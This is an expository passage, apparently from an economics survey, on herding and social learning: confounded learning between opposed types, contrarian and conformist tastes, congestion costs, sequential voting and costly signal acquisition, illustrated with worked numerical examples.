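With these cutoffs and signals, a confounding belief exists for any share of matchers between 20 and 80 per cent. With the share fixed at 60 per cent, one exists if the mismatchers' cutoff is above 0.6 or below 0.4. Smith and Sørensen prove more generally that, with two actions and unbounded, continuously distributed signals, a confounding belief exists if the opposed types' preferences differ enough, subject to a condition on how common very strong signals are.

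Confounding depends on types being hidden. If onlookers with a belief of 0.789 could see the type of a person who took action 2, their odds on H would rise about threefold for a mismatcher and fall by a factor of 8.5 for a matcher. Past actions contain plenty of evidence, but onlookers cannot tell which state it favors without knowing who was which type.

### Whether beliefs settle there

A belief that would stay put if it arrived at 0.789 need not ever get there. What matters is how each action changes a small gap between the public belief and 0.789. In the example, action 1 multiplies the gap by about 0.82 and action 2 multiplies it by about 1.38. Call these factors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of the two actions at the confounding belief. The gap tends to shrink if

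*p*₁ ln|*s*₁| + *p*₂ ln|*s*₂| < 0

Here the sum is −0.031, so the gap typically shrinks by about 3 per cent per person. The sum must be negative because an onlooker cannot expect her belief to drift in either direction, so the probability-weighted average of the two factors is 1. If two unequal positive factors average 1, their logarithms average less than zero. Smith and Sørensen show that, outside degenerate cases, a confounding belief in their model is locally stable, so beliefs that start close enough to it have a positive chance of settling there.

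In the example, the pull extends much further. No single action can move the public belief across 0.789, so a group that starts at 0.5 can end up only at 0.789 or certain of L. If H is true, the group cannot become certain of L, so it ends up at 0.789 with probability one. If L is true, it learns the truth with probability 0.73 and stalls at 0.789 with probability 0.27. A group that starts at 0.9, by contrast, can learn that H is true but never that L is.

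Stability can fail in related settings. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study people who all want to match the state but see only their predecessors' outcomes, as when a farmer sees her neighbour's yield but not his planting technique. If a good harvest mostly shows that the technique suited the soil, a confounding belief always exists. When private signals are very noisy, however, a slight change in the public belief makes almost everyone switch technique. Beliefs then overshoot the confounding point, and the group learns the truth from almost every starting belief. When signals are very accurate, the point is stable and learning fails from a range of starting beliefs. Private information therefore has a drawback here that it does not have when people see actions, because it makes a neighbour's action harder to guess.

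### Confounding, cascades and type-specific herds

In confounded learning, unlike in a cascade, people's actions depend on their signals as much as ever, but the overall mix of actions carries no information. Accuracy at a public belief of 0.789 therefore depends on the state. If H is true, 87 per cent of people choose correctly for their type. If L is true, only 53 per cent do, mainly because 62 per cent of matchers follow the wrong public belief.

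A public signal of ordinary strength restarts learning in a confounded group, as it does in a fragile cascade, but the public belief can drift back to where it was. Suppose the belief is 0.789 and the public signal is right two times in three. If the signal is correct, the group learns the truth with probability one half and otherwise returns to 0.789. If the signal is misleading, the group always returns to 0.789.

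Opposed types can also form *type-specific herds*, in which everyone of the same type takes the same action. If the example group becomes sure of H, all the matchers take action 1 and all the mismatchers take action 2. An onlooker then sees a permanent 60–40 split among people who agree completely about the facts. In the confounded group, she would see a 68–32 split among people who still have reason to doubt them. A lasting split in choices therefore doesn't show that people are still unsure of the facts.

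A type-specific herd is always right when signals are unbounded, but every type can be wrong at once when they are bounded. To illustrate this in Smith and Sørensen's framework, suppose signals are bounded as in the earlier investment case, 60 per cent of people are matchers with a cutoff of 0.5, and the rest are mismatchers with a cutoff of 0.4. The confounding belief is then about 0.41. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the possible outcomes are as follows.

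| True state | Type-specific herds suited to H | Confounded learning |
|---|---|---|
| H | 55% | 45% |
| L | 37% | 63% |

If L is true, this group never settles on the right actions, and more than a third of the time everybody settles on the wrong one.

With these bounded signals and cutoffs, every mixture of the two types has a confounding belief, even if one type is very rare. Matchers respond to their signals when the public belief is between 0.33 and 0.6, and mismatchers respond when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Matchers barely respond just above 0.33, and mismatchers barely respond just below 0.5. At some belief between those two points, the larger group's weaker response exactly offsets the smaller group's stronger one.

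### What prevents exact cancellation

Confounding requires opposed types whose responses cancel exactly. If signals come in a few fixed strengths, responses change in jumps and usually skip the point where they cancel. For example, if signals are right two times in three, everyone who uses their signal responds equally strongly, so matchers and mismatchers cancel only if their numbers are equal. A third action makes cancellation harder because each action must be equally likely in both states, so one public belief would have to satisfy two separate equations. Smith and Sørensen show that, with three actions, confounding happens only by coincidence if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded, the third action may go unused near the confounding belief, which leaves one equation to satisfy.

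Even with only two actions, changing circumstances can give a confounding belief a second equation to satisfy. Wang (2021), in *Fragility of Confounded Learning*, studies a population of matchers and mismatchers in which a shock of fixed size, occurring at random with a known probability, changes the payoff from one action. Everyone can see which earlier people chose under a shock, but types remain hidden. Signals have continuous, bounded densities. A confounding belief must now make actions uninformative both with and without the shock. Wang proves that for almost all signal distributions and almost all shock sizes, no such belief exists.

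In the worked example, suppose that people are sometimes offered a subsidy of 0.1 for taking action 2, and that matchers gain 1 from a correct choice. Mismatchers gain 1 from action 1 in state L and 0.25 from action 2 in state H, which puts their cutoff at 0.8 without the subsidy. The subsidy raises the matchers' cutoff from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers the mismatchers' from 0.8 to 0.72. At a public belief of 0.789, 63 per cent of the people offered the subsidy take action 1 if H is true, and 60 per cent if L is true, so their choices move the belief away from 0.789. There is also a confounding belief with the subsidy, at about 0.86, but choices made without the subsidy move the belief away from that point.

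Wang's result implies complete learning in almost all cases when signals are unbounded, but with bounded signals it rules out only confounding, not wrong herds. The result also depends on the shocks being public. If nobody could tell who had received the subsidy, its recipients would amount to two more hidden types, and a single equation would again be enough for confounding.

Differences in taste can even help a group learn if the state moves everyone the same way. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), in *Social learning with private and common values*, let each person's payoff depend on her action, the state and her private taste. A better restaurant is better for everybody, but some diners like its cuisine more than others do. If tastes are spread widely enough, some people are always close to indifferent, and their signals decide what they do. Since nobody responds to signals in the opposite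 direction and cancels them out, the record always reveals the state eventually, even with signals that would produce a cascade if everyone had the same taste.

A crowd may take a very long time to learn the true state. Suppose restaurant A is worth 1 more than B in one state and 1 less in the other, private tastes for A over B are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and private signals are right two times in three. When the public belief that A is better is 0.8, 60.5 per cent of people choose A if it is better and 58.0 per cent if it is worse. It then takes about 180 choices to provide as much evidence as one private signal made public. At a public belief of 0.99, it takes about 38,000. A crowd that is nearly certain of the wrong state can therefore stay that way for a long time. Once its confidence starts to slip, each choice becomes more informative and the correction speeds up. This fits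 Goeree and colleagues' finding that beliefs can stay on the wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly.

When there are more than two states, preferences matter for learning even if everyone shares them. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, assume a single shared taste, independent signals that never rule out a state, and no direct effect of one person's action on another's payoff. People need not see every earlier choice, but they must not keep relying on the same few early ones. The condition they propose, *excludability*, requires that whichever of two actions is better, some signal can make a person almost certain that it is, unless she had already ruled that possibility out. Excludability guarantees that people end up choosing as well as if they knew the state. If it fails and the number of states is finite, learning fails for at least some set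 of available actions.

The condition is weaker than requiring every state to have a signal that could nearly prove it. In one of their simulations, three ordered states each have a matching action, and signals are normally distributed around the true state. The middle state is true, but the group initially gives it a probability of only 0.1, and no signal could persuade the first person to take the middle action. But a very high signal can convince someone that the lowest action is wrong, and a very low signal can convince someone that the highest action is wrong. People switch between the two extreme actions until the middle state becomes credible, then settle on the right action.

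Signals that lead people with some preferences to the truth can fail to do so for people with others. Kartik and colleagues also consider a state that could be any whole number. Each number has a matching action, and there is also a safe action that is nearly as good as the right one and better than all the others. From some starting beliefs, no signal makes anyone sure enough of a particular number to give up the safe action, so everybody takes it forever. Preferences can also make learning easier. People might, for example, choose any number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from a state that is either 0 or 1. Even bounded signals then lead them to the truth, because every change in a person's belief changes her choice a little.

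These results do not hold for a mix of matchers and mismatchers. When everyone has the same taste, a group can get stuck only at a belief where the next person would ignore any signal, and excludability rules out such beliefs unless everyone is already choosing correctly. In the worked example, signals are unbounded and a group of either type alone would learn the truth, but the mixed group's belief gets stuck at 0.789 even though everyone still uses their signals.

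## When people prefer to differ from, or match, earlier choices

Unlike the Dallas driver, a contrarian avoids the busy road simply because others chose it. What onlookers can learn from her choice depends on how she weighs her preference for being different against the evidence about which road is better, and a mild preference can have very different effects from a strong one.

Economists usually add popularity to the payoff of the standard model. A person gains 1 if she picks the better option and loses *k* times the share of her predecessors who picked the same option as she did. If *k* is positive she is a contrarian, if it is negative she is a conformist, and if it is zero she is neutral, like everyone in the standard model. Let *z* be the share of predecessors who chose A, and let *q* be her belief that A is better once she has seen her signal. Choosing A is worth *q* − *kz* to her,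 and choosing B is worth (1 − *q*) − *k*(1 − *z*). She therefore picks A if

*q* ≥ 1/2 + *k*(*z* − 1/2)

The right-hand side is her cutoff. When earlier choices are evenly split, the cutoff is 1/2 regardless of her taste. When everyone before her has chosen A, it is 0.7 for a contrarian with *k* = 0.4 and 0.3 for a conformist with *k* = −0.4.

Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, point out that penalizing people for choosing the same option as others is equivalent to rewarding them for choosing the less popular one, since the two payoffs differ only by a constant. The same formula can therefore describe a diner who hates queues and an analyst who earns more for a distinctive recommendation. They also stress that popularity and evidence can change separately. A choice that reveals nothing leaves the public belief unchanged, but it still changes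 popularity, *z*, and therefore the next person's cutoff.

### Mild and strong contrarians in the same crowd

In this illustrative example, signals are right two times in three, and the first two people, whom everyone knows to be neutral, have both picked A. As before, that puts the public belief in A at 0.8, and *z* is 1. The third person's belief will be 0.89 if her signal favours A and 0.67 if it favours B.

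| Third person | Cutoff | Choice with a signal for A | Choice with a signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist, *k* = −0.4 | 0.3 | A | A |
| Neutral, *k* = 0 | 0.5 | A | A |
| Mild contrarian, *k* = 0.4 | 0.7 | A | B |
| Strong contrarian, *k* = 0.8 | 0.9 | B | B |

Only the mild contrarian's choice reveals her signal, because her dislike of matching others roughly offsets the evidence in the record and leaves her signal to decide. The strong contrarian would dissent with either signal, so onlookers who knew her taste would learn nothing from her choice. At this point in the record, a contrarian reveals her signal if *k* is between 1/3 and 7/9.

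If onlookers can't tell mild contrarians from strong ones, strong contrarians weaken the evidence in a dissent, just as automatic opponents do. Suppose a tenth of people are mild contrarians, a tenth are strong contrarians and the rest are neutral or conformist. A dissent by the third person then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 and lowers the odds on A from 4:1 to 3.2:1.

An automatic opponent would keep opposing the crowd, but a strong contrarian may not. The dissent has cut *z* to 2/3, which lowers the strong contrarian's cutoff to 0.63 and the mild contrarian's to 0.57. With a signal for B, the fourth person's belief in A would be 0.62. A mild contrarian would now copy the majority whatever her signal, while a strong one would follow her signal. A single choice has reversed which of them follows her signal, so which contrarians are useful to a group depends on the record of earlier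 choices.

Conformists need more contrary evidence than neutral people before they use their own signals again. One published signal for B is enough for a neutral third person, but the conformist in the table needs three. A longer unanimous run would not raise that number, because *z* is already 1. The number rises with the size of the crowd only if conformists care about how many people are in it. If each extra companion is worth 0.1 to a conformist, she will follow any majority that leads by more than ten, even when she is certain that it is wrong.

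When everyone is a conformist, even a slight preference for matching others makes the second person copy the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that she would otherwise be undecided if her signal contradicted the first person's choice, so she now copies it regardless of her signal, and so does everyone after her. If each signal is right two-thirds of the time, the crowd is wrong a third of the time, the same as when neutral people copy the person before them whenever they are undecided.

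### When everyone dislikes popularity equally

Most theorems about these tastes assume that everyone has the same *k*. In *Congested Observational Learning*, Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014) study a population of equally contrarian people. Signals are bounded, and people care only about how many others made the same choice before them, not how many will do so later.

When the penalty for company depends on shares, as in the payoff above, learning is complete if and only if *k* is at least 1. The cutoff cannot exceed (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is below 1, this limit is also below 1, so the public belief can become strong enough to outweigh both the most contrary signal and the largest possible penalty. From then on everyone herds, possibly on the wrong option. If *k* is 1 or more, a long enough run of identical choices raises the cutoff above any belief short of certainty, so someone must eventually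 choose differently.

Many people may copy before someone breaks from the herd. Suppose that everyone has *k* = 0.4, signals are right two times in three, and the first four choices are A, A, B, A. Each of these choices reveals a signal, so the public odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A. The fifth person's cutoff for choosing A is 0.6. A signal for B would leave her belief in A at 0.67, so she copies whatever her signal is. The next seven people also copy, but each of their choices raises *z* and therefore the cutoff. By the thirteenth person, only one of the twelve earlier choices is B and the cutoff has reached 0.67, so a signal for B is enough to make her pick B. Eyster and colleagues call this a temporary cascade. Unlike a cascade in the standard model, it ends without any outside news.

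In this population, the interludes end permanently when the public odds reach 8 to 1. Even a person who then received a signal for B would have a belief of 0.8, above the cutoff, which can never exceed 0.7. The final herd is wrong one time in nine, compared with one in five for neutral people.

Complete learning requires only that someone later will always reveal something, even if most people reveal nothing. The waits between revealing choices can become very long. Suppose *k* = 1, the public odds on A are 1,000 to 1, and 10 of the first 1,000 people chose B. A signal for B will not change anyone's choice until fewer than one in 501 choices have been for B, so about 4,000 people in a row will copy the majority.

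A second condition is needed because people could also leave the crowd without using their signals. If popularity changed in large jumps, the cutoff might move back and forth between levels where everyone picks A and levels where everyone picks B, without ever landing in the range where signals matter. Eyster and colleagues rule this out with their *no gaps* condition. Roughly, if the record never settles on one option, popularity must eventually come arbitrarily close to every level between those that keep recurring. Shares satisfy this condition because the thousandth choice moves *z* by at most a thousandth.

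The condition fails if people care only about what the last person did. With *k* = 1, the cutoff is 1 after somebody chooses A and 0 after somebody chooses B. From the second person on, everyone therefore does the opposite of the person before, and only the first choice reflects a signal. People would learn the truth if they cared about the whole record instead. They can see every earlier choice in both cases, and the only difference is which choices affect their payoffs.

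Learning also depends on how the dislike of popularity grows with an option's share. If it grows without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent, learning is complete for every positive *k*, however small. A price that rises with demand can also act as a congestion cost, as in financial markets.

### When people count heads

People dislike restaurant queues and crowded beaches because of the number of people there, not the proportion of all earlier choosers they represent. Eyster and colleagues also consider absolute costs, in which a person loses *k* for each predecessor who made the same choice. They credit Alexander Gaigl's unpublished 2009 paper, *Observational Learning & Strategic Externalities*, with analysing this case earlier. Gaigl worked out when herds and cascades can occur, and what people learn when signals take only two values. The 2014 paper by Eyster and colleagues allows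 other signals and other costs.

With absolute costs, only the lead of one option over the other matters. If A leads by *d* people, the cutoff is 1/2 + *kd*/2. When *k* = 0.1, the cutoff reaches 1 at a lead of ten. At that point even someone certain that A is better would not prefer to join it, so no herd can last. But learning is never complete, because each choice always moves the cutoff by *k*/2, which can make it skip the range where signals affect choices.

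For example, suppose signals are right two times in three and the public odds on A have reached 64 to 1. The next person's belief in A will be 0.970 if her signal favours B and 0.992 if it favours A. If A leads by nine, the cutoff is 0.95, so she picks A with either signal. If A leads by ten, the cutoff is 1, so she picks B with either signal. The lead therefore alternates between nine and ten forever, and no one's choice reveals anything about their signal.

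This could not have happened at odds of 32 to 1. The two possible beliefs would have been 0.941 and 0.985, on either side of the 0.95 cutoff, so a person who found A ahead by nine would have followed her signal. Uninformative alternation can begin only when the public belief is strong enough that both possible beliefs fall between neighbouring cutoffs. A smaller *k* puts the cutoffs closer together, so the public belief has to be stronger.

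Eyster and colleagues calculate how strong the public belief must become. If signals are right two times in three, the public belief in A must settle above 0.96 or below 0.04 when *k* = 0.1, and above 0.996 or below 0.004 when *k* = 0.01. When *k* is zero, it cannot rise above 0.8 or fall below 0.2. The contrast is greater for weaker signals. If signals are right five times in nine, neutral people never become more than 61 per cent sure of either option, but people with *k* = 0.001 end up about 99.9 per cent sure of one of them.

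Groups this confident are seldom wrong. In the two-in-three example, learning stops at odds of 64 to 1 when *k* = 0.1, and the group is wrong one time in 65. When *k* = 0.01, it stops at 512 to 1, and the group is wrong one time in 513.

Even a taste too weak for most people to notice makes a large difference, because the effect of a small *k* eventually adds up. Someone with *k* = 0.01 behaves almost exactly like a neutral person in a queue of five, but not in a queue of ninety. As *k* shrinks, people early in the queue behave more as they do in the standard model, and the departure from it appears later in the queue but does not disappear.

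A smaller *k* therefore also means slower learning. If the first two people pick A, the number of people who copy before anyone uses her own signal again is two when *k* = 0.1, 32 when *k* = 0.01, and 332 when *k* = 0.001. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the long run is a particular weakness when comparing values of *k*. For a group of a hundred people, *k* = 0.001 is practically the same as zero, and the crowd will be wrong as often as in the standard model.

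The small-*k* result also requires costs that can grow without limit, and whether they can may depend on what people see. Eyster and colleagues describe a restaurant where diners wait in line and are served at random. If served diners leave by a back door that newcomers cannot see, newcomers can only estimate the length of the queue. If each waiting diner has a one-in-ten chance of being served in each period, that estimate never exceeds ten, even if everybody has gone to that restaurant. A person with a small enough *k* will never be put off by the queue, so the group can herd. If diners leave by the front door, newcomers see the actual queue, which will sometimes grow very long by chance. Somebody will then try the other restaurant, and as *k* approaches zero, the probability that the public belief ends up close to the truth approaches one. The result still holds if people can also eat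 at home, as long as queues clear when nobody joins them.

### How many people end up choosing correctly

Contrarians who have learned the truth do not all act on it. Suppose that cost depends on shares, *k* is at least 1, and everyone has become practically certain that A is better. The cutoff equals 1 when

*z* = 1/2 + 1/(2*k*)

If A's share is below this level, the next person picks A. If it is above, she picks B because fewer people have chosen it, even though she knows it is worse. The share of correct choices therefore tends to 1/2 + 1/(2*k*). The long-run results for two-in-three signals and a population that shares one *k* are as follows.

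| *k* | Chance that the public belief settles on the wrong option | Expected long-run share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% |

Increasing *k*, the strength of people's dislike of matching earlier choices, improves both beliefs and choices up to *k* = 1. Above that, beliefs cannot improve further and choices get worse. At *k* = 5, people in a group that knows the truth choose correctly less often than people who each rely on one signal that is right two times in three. With absolute costs, the long-run share of correct choices is one half for every positive *k*, because people end up alternating between the options.

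A wrong choice may not be a mistake for the person who makes it. A diner who goes to the worse restaurant to avoid a queue gets what she prefers. Eyster and colleagues caution against comparing welfare between populations with different tastes. Accuracy matters most to someone who doesn't share those tastes, such as a health authority that wants patients to get the better treatment.

Such an authority might want to give neutral people a contrarian incentive of the right size. In the scheme that Eyster and colleagues propose, each person pays a charge equal to the share of predecessors who made the same choice, which gives everyone *k* = 1. The authority gives the money to later people, whatever they choose. In the long run, almost everybody picks the better option. The charge for that option approaches 1, which cancels the advantage of being right, so people are nearly indifferent between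 the options and still respond to evidence. The scheme needs no outside money, unlike the subsidy for contrarian actions that Brandl and colleagues analysed. But it guarantees only that the share of choices that are mistakes shrinks towards zero, and the total number of mistakes may still grow without limit.

A few contrarians in a neutral crowd cannot be relied on to make learning complete. Suppose a tenth of the population has *k* = 1.5, everyone else is neutral, and nobody can see who is who. Once the neutral people have settled on A, its share will approach at least 90 per cent. At a share of 90 per cent, the contrarians' cutoff is 1.1, so they all pick B whatever their signals. The record stays at about 90 to 10, and nobody learns any more from it. If everyone had *k* = 1.5, learning would be complete, because their choices would keep popularity near the level at which signals affect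 decisions. A small minority has too little influence on the record to do that.

### How a taste for differing can start a herd sooner

The long-run results suggest that contrarian tastes delay herds, though over the first few choices they can bring them on sooner. Heinsalu (2019), in *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, again gives everyone the same *k* and measures popularity by shares, but lets some signals be stronger than others.

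Two matching choices can be much better evidence when they come from contrarians than when they come from neutral people. If the first person picks A, a neutral second person will copy him if her signal favours A, and also if it favours B only weakly. Her agreement therefore shows little more than that she did not have a strong signal for B. A contrarian would choose B even on a weak signal for it, so her agreement shows that her own signal favoured A. The third person may find the two choices so convincing that she copies them whatever her own signal, even though she also prefers to differ.

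The parameter values in Heinsalu's first numerical example do not meet the conditions of the theorem they illustrate, because the second person would still copy the first even when a weak signal pointed the other way. The conditions do hold if, for example, the two options start out equally likely to be better, a fifth of signals are strong and right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the rest are weak and right 98.5 per cent of the time.

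| | Everyone neutral | Everyone has *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second person dissents if she has | a strong contrary signal | any contrary signal |
| Public odds after two matching choices | 101 to 1 | about 6,600 to 1 |
| Third person with a strong contrary signal | follows it | copies the others |
| Probability that the third person herds | 0 | 0.976 |
| Second person is right | 99.0% | 98.8% |
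| Third person is right | 99.2% | 99.96% |

A strong signal gives odds of 999 to 1. It easily outweighs two matching choices by neutral people, but not by contrarians, so the contrarians herd as soon as the first two choices match. That happens 97.6 per cent of the time.

This fits the finding that contrarian tastes improve long-run learning, because a herd that starts early can have more evidence behind it. Before a contrarian joins a herd, the public belief must outweigh both her strongest signal and her dislike of the crowd. In the example, strong signals stop mattering to neutral people only after 13 matching choices in a row, when the public odds are about 1,170 to 1. They stop mattering to contrarians after two choices, when the odds are more than five times as high.

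Heinsalu argues that the early increase in herding will make correct decisions less common overall if decisions in the far future count for less. The example does not support that as a general claim. The second person loses a little accuracy by following weak signals she would otherwise have ignored, but the third person gains more than that. The probability of herding is a poor measure of how well a group is learning, because it reflects when people stop adding evidence but not how much they had gathered by then.

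Conversely, a taste for conforming can delay a herd by making agreement weaker evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of signals are strong (right 98.9 per cent of the time), 10 per cent are medium (right 94.5 per cent of the time) and 10 per cent are weak (right 51 per cent of the time). If everyone is neutral, the second person dissents when she has a medium or strong contrary signal, and the third person herds with probability 0.93. If everyone has a slight taste for conforming, with *k* = −0.1, the second person no longer dissents on a medium signal. Because her agreement is then less informative, the third person will follow a strong contrary signal, and the probability that the third person herds falls to zero.

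The delay is short, because the fourth person herds if the third also agrees. The effect also requires signal strengths in a narrow range, since the second person's medium signal must be just strong enough to make her dissent when she is neutral. This is consistent with the long-run result for conformists. Eyster and colleagues report that when everyone has a taste for conformity and signals are bounded, a herd is certain to form eventually and learning is always incomplete.

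### Voters who look ahead

In all these models, people care only about what others have already done. But a voter who wants to back the winner has to guess how others will vote later, because the winner isn't known until voting ends. Callander (2007), in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, studies an infinite sequence of voters who want the better candidate to win and also want to have voted for the winner. Callander finds an equilibrium in which a bandwagon starts with probability one, although it may take more than the one or two favourable votes that would start a cascade.

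When voters want to back a winner, Callander finds that simultaneous voting is preferable in close contests and sequential voting in lopsided ones. Sequential voting does better in lopsided contests because of bandwagons.

It is less clear whether bandwagons need conformists. Callander (2002), in *Voting and Electoral Competition*, concluded that they begin only if voters want to vote for the winner as well as choose the better candidate. Ali and Kartik (2006), in *A Theory of Momentum in Sequential Voting*, then found that bandwagons can form in equilibrium even if voters don't care about backing the winner. Some of their voters are partisans who back one candidate whatever the evidence, and the others want the better candidate to win and learn from earlier votes. Because everyone knows roughly how many partisans each candidate has, a candidate who does better than expected gains support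 and can start a bandwagon even while behind. This cannot happen in Callander's model, so it could help distinguish the two explanations. Evidence on whether voters like to back winners was inconclusive when Ali and Kartik reviewed it.

People who care about one another's decisions might be expected to oppose the crowd for unselfish reasons. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, consider groups whose members all want others to choose correctly, such as donors to a shared cause or farmers who share risks. If choosing the option that looks better would start a herd, a member might be tempted to choose the other one so that those who choose later keep using their own signals. She would be dissenting only for their benefit, not because she dislikes popular options.

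Ali and Kartik prove that an equilibrium exists in which everyone picks the option that seems better on the evidence, as selfish people would, and herds form as usual. Their proof assumes that everyone agrees on how likely an option must be to be right before it is worth choosing, and it does not rule out other equilibria that aggregate information better.

A well-meant dissent may achieve nothing. Suppose that each person's signal is right with probability two-thirds, that the first person picked A, and that the second also has a signal for A. If she picks A, the others follow, and the herd is right with probability 0.8. If she picks B, the others take her choice for a real signal and start afresh from even odds. The cascade that eventually forms is again right with probability 0.8, but she has made the worse choice herself and the next person has only his own signal to rely on.

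## Whether rewards for dissent make people gather evidence

So far, everyone has received a private signal without effort. But an analyst who would need a week to study a company's accounts, or a farmer who would need to plant a test plot, may prefer to look at what others have chosen instead.

Suppose a correct choice is worth 1, and signals are right two times in three and cost 0.05 each. The first person is right half the time without a signal and two-thirds of the time with one, so she buys one. If she picks A, the public belief in A is 0.67. A signal for A would not change the second person's choice, and a signal for B would only bring him to even odds, so he wouldn't pay anything for a signal. He copies her, and so does everyone after him. The crowd is wrong one time in three, compared with one in five when signals are free. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes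 an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which theory also predicted that only the first player would buy a signal, but participants bought more signals than predicted.

A reward for dissent might give people who decide later a reason to investigate, but it might also lead them to dissent without investigating, in which case onlookers would learn nothing from their dissent.

### Costly signals without a taste for popularity

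Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, studied successive generations of people who try to predict a number and see only a noisy average of earlier predictions. These people have no preference for matching or opposing others. Each chooses the precision of her own signal about the number and pays more for greater precision, which is defined as one divided by the variance of the signal's noise.

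Her expected squared error is one divided by the total precision of her public and private information. If public precision is τ, the first bit of private precision reduces this error at a rate of 1/τ² per unit. Once that rate falls to the marginal cost of the first bit, she buys nothing. If that marginal cost is 0.01, for example, people stop buying when public precision reaches 10. Public information can therefore accumulate without limit only if the first bit has a marginal cost of zero. Even then, people learn more slowly than they would from free signals.

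In *Herding with costly information*, Ali (2018) models people who differ in what information costs them. Nobody in the model acquires information that cannot change her action, so when there are only two actions, a weak signal is useless to someone who trusts a confident crowd. Complete learning then requires that some people can get, at an arbitrarily small cost, a signal strong enough to overturn the crowd's belief, however confident the crowd is. If every change in belief changes the best action, as when people predict a number, any informative signal is enough, provided that some people can get it at an arbitrarily small cost.

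### How popularity can make a signal worth buying

Ivanik and Lukyanov study costly signals in a population of equally contrarian people who choose between two options. A person picks A if her belief in A is at least the cutoff from the previous section, 1/2 + *k*(*z* − 1/2), where *k* is the strength of her taste and *z* is A's popularity. She sees all earlier choices before deciding whether to buy a signal.

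If her belief in A ends up at *q* and her cutoff is *c*, the better choice is worth 2|*q* − *c*| more than the other. Suppose the public belief in A is 0.8 and a signal is right two times in three. With probability 0.4, the signal favours B and lowers her belief to 0.67. Otherwise, it favours A and raises her belief to 0.89. If her cutoff is 0.8, she starts out indifferent, and switching to B after a signal for B gains her 0.27. The signal is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.107. If her cutoff is 0.7, switching gains her only 0.07, and the signal is worth 0.027. If her cutoff is below 0.67 or above 0.89, she would make the same choice after either signal, so the signal is worth nothing.

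Ivanik and Lukyanov prove that every kind of signal is worth most to a person who would be indifferent between her options without it. A stronger taste for differing therefore makes her more willing to investigate only if it brings her cutoff, the belief at which she is indifferent, closer to the public belief.

Choices made without a signal can also move the cutoff, because they still change A's share. The table shows a group with *k* = 0.8 and a fee of 0.05 per signal, when every signal bought favours A. Popularity starts at one half.

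| Person | Public belief in A | A's share so far | Cutoff | Value of a signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.167 | Buys, picks A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | Picks B without buying |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Picks A without buying |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.119 | Buys, picks A |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.027 | Picks A without buying |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.059 | Buys, picks A |
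| 7 to 25 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.77 to 0.87 | under 0.05 | Pick A without buying |
| 26 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 | just over 0.05 | Buys, picks A |

The second person dissents without gathering evidence, because the first choice has pushed A's share to 100 per cent. The third person goes back to A, also without gathering evidence. Their choices bring the cutoff close to the public belief, so it is worthwhile for the fourth person to acquire a signal. The waits between investigations tend to get longer because each new choice moves A's share less than the one before. After the sixth person, 19 people copy the majority before anyone investigates again.

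### When people keep buying until they know the truth

Under Ivanik and Lukyanov's criterion, learning is complete from every uncertain starting belief if and only if, at every uncertain belief, some signal is worth more than its cost at the most favourable cutoff that popularity can produce. The criterion applies when each new choice moves popularity by less and less but the steps still add up to infinity, as they do for simple shares. There may be a fixed fee for buying any signal, as long as the fee eventually shrinks to zero.

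The first of the two facts that the proof combines is that popularity follows the public belief. A person whose belief is above the cutoff picks A, which raises the next cutoff, and a person whose belief is below the cutoff picks B, which lowers the next cutoff. As the public belief settles, the cutoff approaches it, or gets as close to it as *k* allows.

The second is a limit on how much useful information people can buy. A signal worth *D* to its buyer moves the public belief by at least *D* on average. The squares of these values have an expected sum of at most μ(1 − μ), the prior variance, where μ is the starting belief. If the public belief settled where a signal was still profitable, people would keep buying signals of substantial value forever and exceed this limit, so the belief must settle at certainty.

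Ivanik and Lukyanov apply the criterion to Gaussian signals. Each signal equals 1 in one state and 0 in the other, plus normally distributed noise, and a signal of precision ρ costs κρ^β, where κ and β are positive constants. Learning is complete exactly when *k* ≥ 1 and β > 1/2. The first condition allows popularity to make people indifferent at any belief. The second requires the cost of a weak signal to vanish faster than the square root of its precision, because at indifference such a signal is worth about

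0.8 μ(1 − μ)√ρ

where μ is now the current public belief. A weak signal typically shifts a person's belief by an amount proportional to √ρ, and if she is indifferent, even a tiny shift decides her choice. When people predict a number, as in Burguet and Vives's model, a tiny shift in belief changes the prediction only slightly, and the gain is proportional to the square of the shift, and so to ρ itself. A cost proportional to precision therefore eventually stops purchases in their model but not in this one.

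For example, suppose κ = β = 1, so that a signal's cost equals its precision, and the public belief is 0.99. A signal of precision 0.0001 is worth about 0.00008 to an indifferent person, which is less than it costs. Dividing the precision by 100 divides the cost by 100 but the value by only 10, so a signal of precision 0.000001 is worth about eight times its cost.

Learning from such weak signals is very slow. At a belief of 0.99, the most profitable signal has a precision of about 0.000016. I calculate from the same formula that it would take more than 40,000 such purchases to provide as much public evidence as one signal that is right two times in three.

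### Weak tastes and fast-moving popularity

If *k* is below 1, popularity cannot make people indifferent between the two options when the public belief is close to certainty. With *k* = 0.5, the cutoff belief at which a person is indifferent never exceeds 0.75. At a public belief of 0.99, no signal is worth more than 0.02, so if cost equals precision, nobody would buy a signal with precision above 0.02. A signal that weak would have to land about 25 standard deviations from its mean to bring a person's belief below 0.75, so nobody buys a signal and learning stops.

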